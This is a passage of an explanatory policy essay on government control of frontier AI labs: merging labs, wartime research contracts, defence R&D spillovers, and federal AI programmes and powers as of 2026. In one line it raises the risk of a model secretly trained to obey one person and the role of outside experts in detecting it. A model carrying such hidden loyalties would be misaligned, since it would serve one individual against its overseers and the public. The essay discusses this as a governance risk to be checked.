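Merging the labs would end the race between them, but it might also lose some benefits of competition, such as companies checking each other's systems and publishing safety research to look responsible. The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling all Western chips should speed up the work, and a bigger lead would leave more time to slow down later. But a single project would be more bureaucratic and perhaps less inventive, and China might respond by merging its own labs. A single project would also have fewer systems to secure, but it would be a much more attractive target.

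Forethought sees concentration of power as the clearest danger of a single project. With several labs, outside experts have the skill and motive to notice if somebody has secretly trained a model to obey one person. Competition also pushes labs to sell their best models widely. A single project would lack these pressures and would be closely tied to one president. Rules could limit it, but without rivals it could ignore them. Forethought's best guess, held with little confidence, is that a merger would do more harm than good.

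The Anthropic dispute supports this concern. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the Pentagon bought from other labs and Anthropic kept its commercial customers. Staff with the same objections in a single project could only obey or resign.

Forethought also doubts that rising costs will force a merger, because two projects could share the revenue and both make money if AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train. Forethought suggests designs between one project and many. A central project could do only the initial training and safety tests, then let many companies fine-tune and sell its models. Or the leading lab could be required to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model, which would limit its lead. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes a US government project as the starting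 point and proposes seven features to make it safer.

### What wartime research contracts did

The US government has led a huge research effort before, which is a partial test of whether it could lead frontier AI development. From 1940 to 1945, the Office of Scientific Research and Development signed more than 2,200 contracts worth over $9 billion in 2022 dollars. They produced many advances, including in radar, jet propulsion and mass-produced penicillin. At the height of the war, the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight US patents, more than five times the share before the war or today.

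Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, collected records of all the contracts and sorted patents by county and technology, so that electronics in one Massachusetts county counts as one cluster. They then compared clusters by the share of their 1940s patents that the office had funded. Before the war, patenting had followed similar trends in the most heavily funded clusters and in those without funding. By 1970 the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40 to 50 percent more patents a year than the unfunded ones.

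The effect was largest in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, home of the main radar laboratory. Electronics patents there rose almost thirtyfold during the war, fell back, and by 1960 were ten times their pre-war level. Gross and Sampat attributed the growth across the country to new firms and inventors that had moved in and learned from each other. They found that neither the wartime contractors' own later patents nor continued government funding explained it. Patenting also shifted more towards the funded technologies in the United States than in Britain and France.

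This is good evidence that a government can change the direction of a country's technology for decades, but not that it could take over frontier development. The wartime office worked mainly through contracts with universities and companies. Many of them kept the patents, which annoyed critics in Congress.

### Whether defence money attracts private money

A government project might help the labs or just take their researchers. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) studied this question for research in general, using data on 26 industries in OECD countries over 23 years and following 12,586 French firms.

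A simple comparison could mislead, because governments may choose to fund industries that are already growing or that are struggling. The economists therefore used changes in national defence research budgets, which depend largely on wars and politics, and divided each change among industries in fixed proportions. Aerospace, for example, always gets far more defence money than textiles, so the rise in US military research after the attacks of September 2001 favoured aerospace for reasons largely unrelated to its commercial prospects.

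Moretti and colleagues found that 10 percent more government-funded research led to 5 to 6 percent more privately funded research in the same industry. The effect on a French firm that received the money was much smaller, about 1.2 percent, with a margin of error that just includes zero. These figures are from the 2020 version of the study; the final version was published in 2025. US defence research grew by a third between 2001 and 2004, which they estimate added only 0.005 percentage points to yearly productivity growth. They didn't test whether defence research works better than other public research.

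### Why these results may not apply to AI

Before the Second World War, the federal government funded very little research outside agriculture, so the wartime contracts added a great deal. Today the same $9 billion is less than a fifth of what OpenAI alone expected to spend on compute in 2026. Gross and Sampat say that their results may be specific to the 1940s, since the innovation system is now bigger, better developed and global.

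The percentages in the defence study can't simply be applied to AI either. Suppose companies spent $200 billion a year on AI research and the government $4 billion. The main estimate would then imply that another $400 million of public money would attract at least $10 billion from companies, which is hard to believe. The estimate makes more sense for an industry such as US aerospace in 2002, where public and private research spending were similar. Moretti and colleagues calculate that each dollar of defence research there brought in about 64 cents of private research.

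The economists acknowledge that public money can also displace private research when public and private projects compete for the same scarce researchers. This is a serious problem in frontier AI. A government project that hired 300 leading researchers would probably take most of them from labs already doing similar work.

Neither study examined what happens when a government takes over companies that already lead their field.

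### What the government is building now

Two federal programmes have names that suggest a new Manhattan Project.

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025. His executive order told the Energy Department to connect the supercomputers and scientific data of its national laboratories, use them to train AI models for science, and test ideas with AI agents and automated laboratories. The aim is to speed up research in fields such as nuclear fusion, new materials and biotechnology. The order doesn't give the government control of any private AI lab. A model trained on chemistry data could be very valuable without being able to replace Claude or ChatGPT.

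The department's computers are large, but smaller than a leading lab's. Solstice, which it announced in October 2025, was to have 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. That is equivalent to roughly 250,000 H100s, about a seventh of what OpenAI was using at the end of that year. But the department runs secure laboratories and is responsible for the country's nuclear warheads. If Congress wanted a government AI lab, the department would be a more natural home for it than the Pentagon.

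The Pentagon's Super Intelligence Office is its former Chief Digital and AI Office, renamed after Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to call AI "super intelligence". The order changed neither the law nor the technology. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports that the office deploys AI tools across the department and oversees the Maven Smart System. Its head, Cameron Stanley, said existing programmes and partnerships would continue "uninterrupted". The office distributes frontier models, and the announcements about its new name included no plans for it to train one.

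However, the public now has less information. The office's new website names only Stanley and his deputy, and in November Pentagon spokespeople wouldn't confirm to Vincent who was running Maven.

### Forms of control short of a takeover

Governments can influence the labs in many ways without owning them. The table ranks the main ones from weakest to strongest.

| Form of control | Position in the United States, December 2026 | What the labs keep |
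| --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary commitments | White House Accord, signed in September | All decisions, including whether to keep their promises |
| Testing before release | Largely by agreement | Research, training and usually the final decision to release |
| Approval before large training runs | Proposed | Choice of methods and products once they have approval |
| Compulsory orders | Possible under the Defense Production Act | Ownership and most research, but less choice of customers |
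| Ownership | Not tried with a frontier lab | Anything from daily management to nothing, depending on the owner's rights |

Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on 29 September. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. The accord leaves research to the companies, and voluntary promises are hard to enforce in court. But the companies may not feel entirely free to refuse, because the administration that asked for the promises also awards contracts and has designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

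Testing a model gives a government information that a lab's promises can't. If officials learn that a new model can break into well-defended networks, they can warn hospitals and power companies before its release. But the lab still decides when to release the model unless officials have the power to delay it. In June 2026 Trump created an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with industry. Stassis (2026) reports in *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* that Emil Michael said two days later that the companies had a duty to be "careful and thoughtful" about models that could become weapons. Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that by August the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures and lawmakers were calling its strategy "ad-hoc". Secrecy may keep useful details from attackers, but it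 also prevents outsiders from judging whether the measures work.

A stronger rule would require a lab to get approval before training a much more capable model. Forethought suggests this as a way to keep several projects while stopping them from cutting corners on safety. The approving body would have great power over the pace of research without doing any itself.

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, lets the president make companies accept government orders and fill them first. Joe Biden made lighter use of it in 2023, requiring developers to report very large training runs and the results of safety tests, but Trump revoked that requirement in January 2025. Hegseth's threat to use the act to get Claude without its restrictions was legally more doubtful, because suppliers can normally reject an order for something they don't sell, and Anthropic could have argued that it had never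 sold such a model. He didn't carry out the threat, so no court ruled on the question.

The act is better suited to chips, which are the same product whoever buys them. With the DX rating that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed, the government could put one lab's chip orders ahead of every other lab's. It could then largely decide which lab reached the frontier without directing any researcher's work.

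### What ownership would and wouldn't bring

A full takeover would almost certainly need an act of Congress. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills on his own authority, even during the Korean War. The government would also have to pay the owners. A small stake costs less and can still bring influence. In 2025 the government acquired about a tenth of Intel and a "golden share" in U.S. Steel that lets it veto certain decisions. A golden share in OpenAI might let officials block a foreign sale or the publication of a model's weights while leaving the research to the company's managers.

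Buying a lab also wouldn't give the government everything that makes the lab a leader. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so the government would need the cloud companies' cooperation too. The researchers could resign, and the monitoring and limits on movement that Aschenbrenner thinks necessary would give them a reason to. Katzke and Futerman expect such measures to deter some of the best candidates.

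Lab staff may become less of an obstacle to a government takeover as AI does more of the research. Aschenbrenner expects AI to have replaced most lab employees by the time superintelligence arrives. A government that held the model weights and the data centres could then continue the work with far fewer of the original staff.
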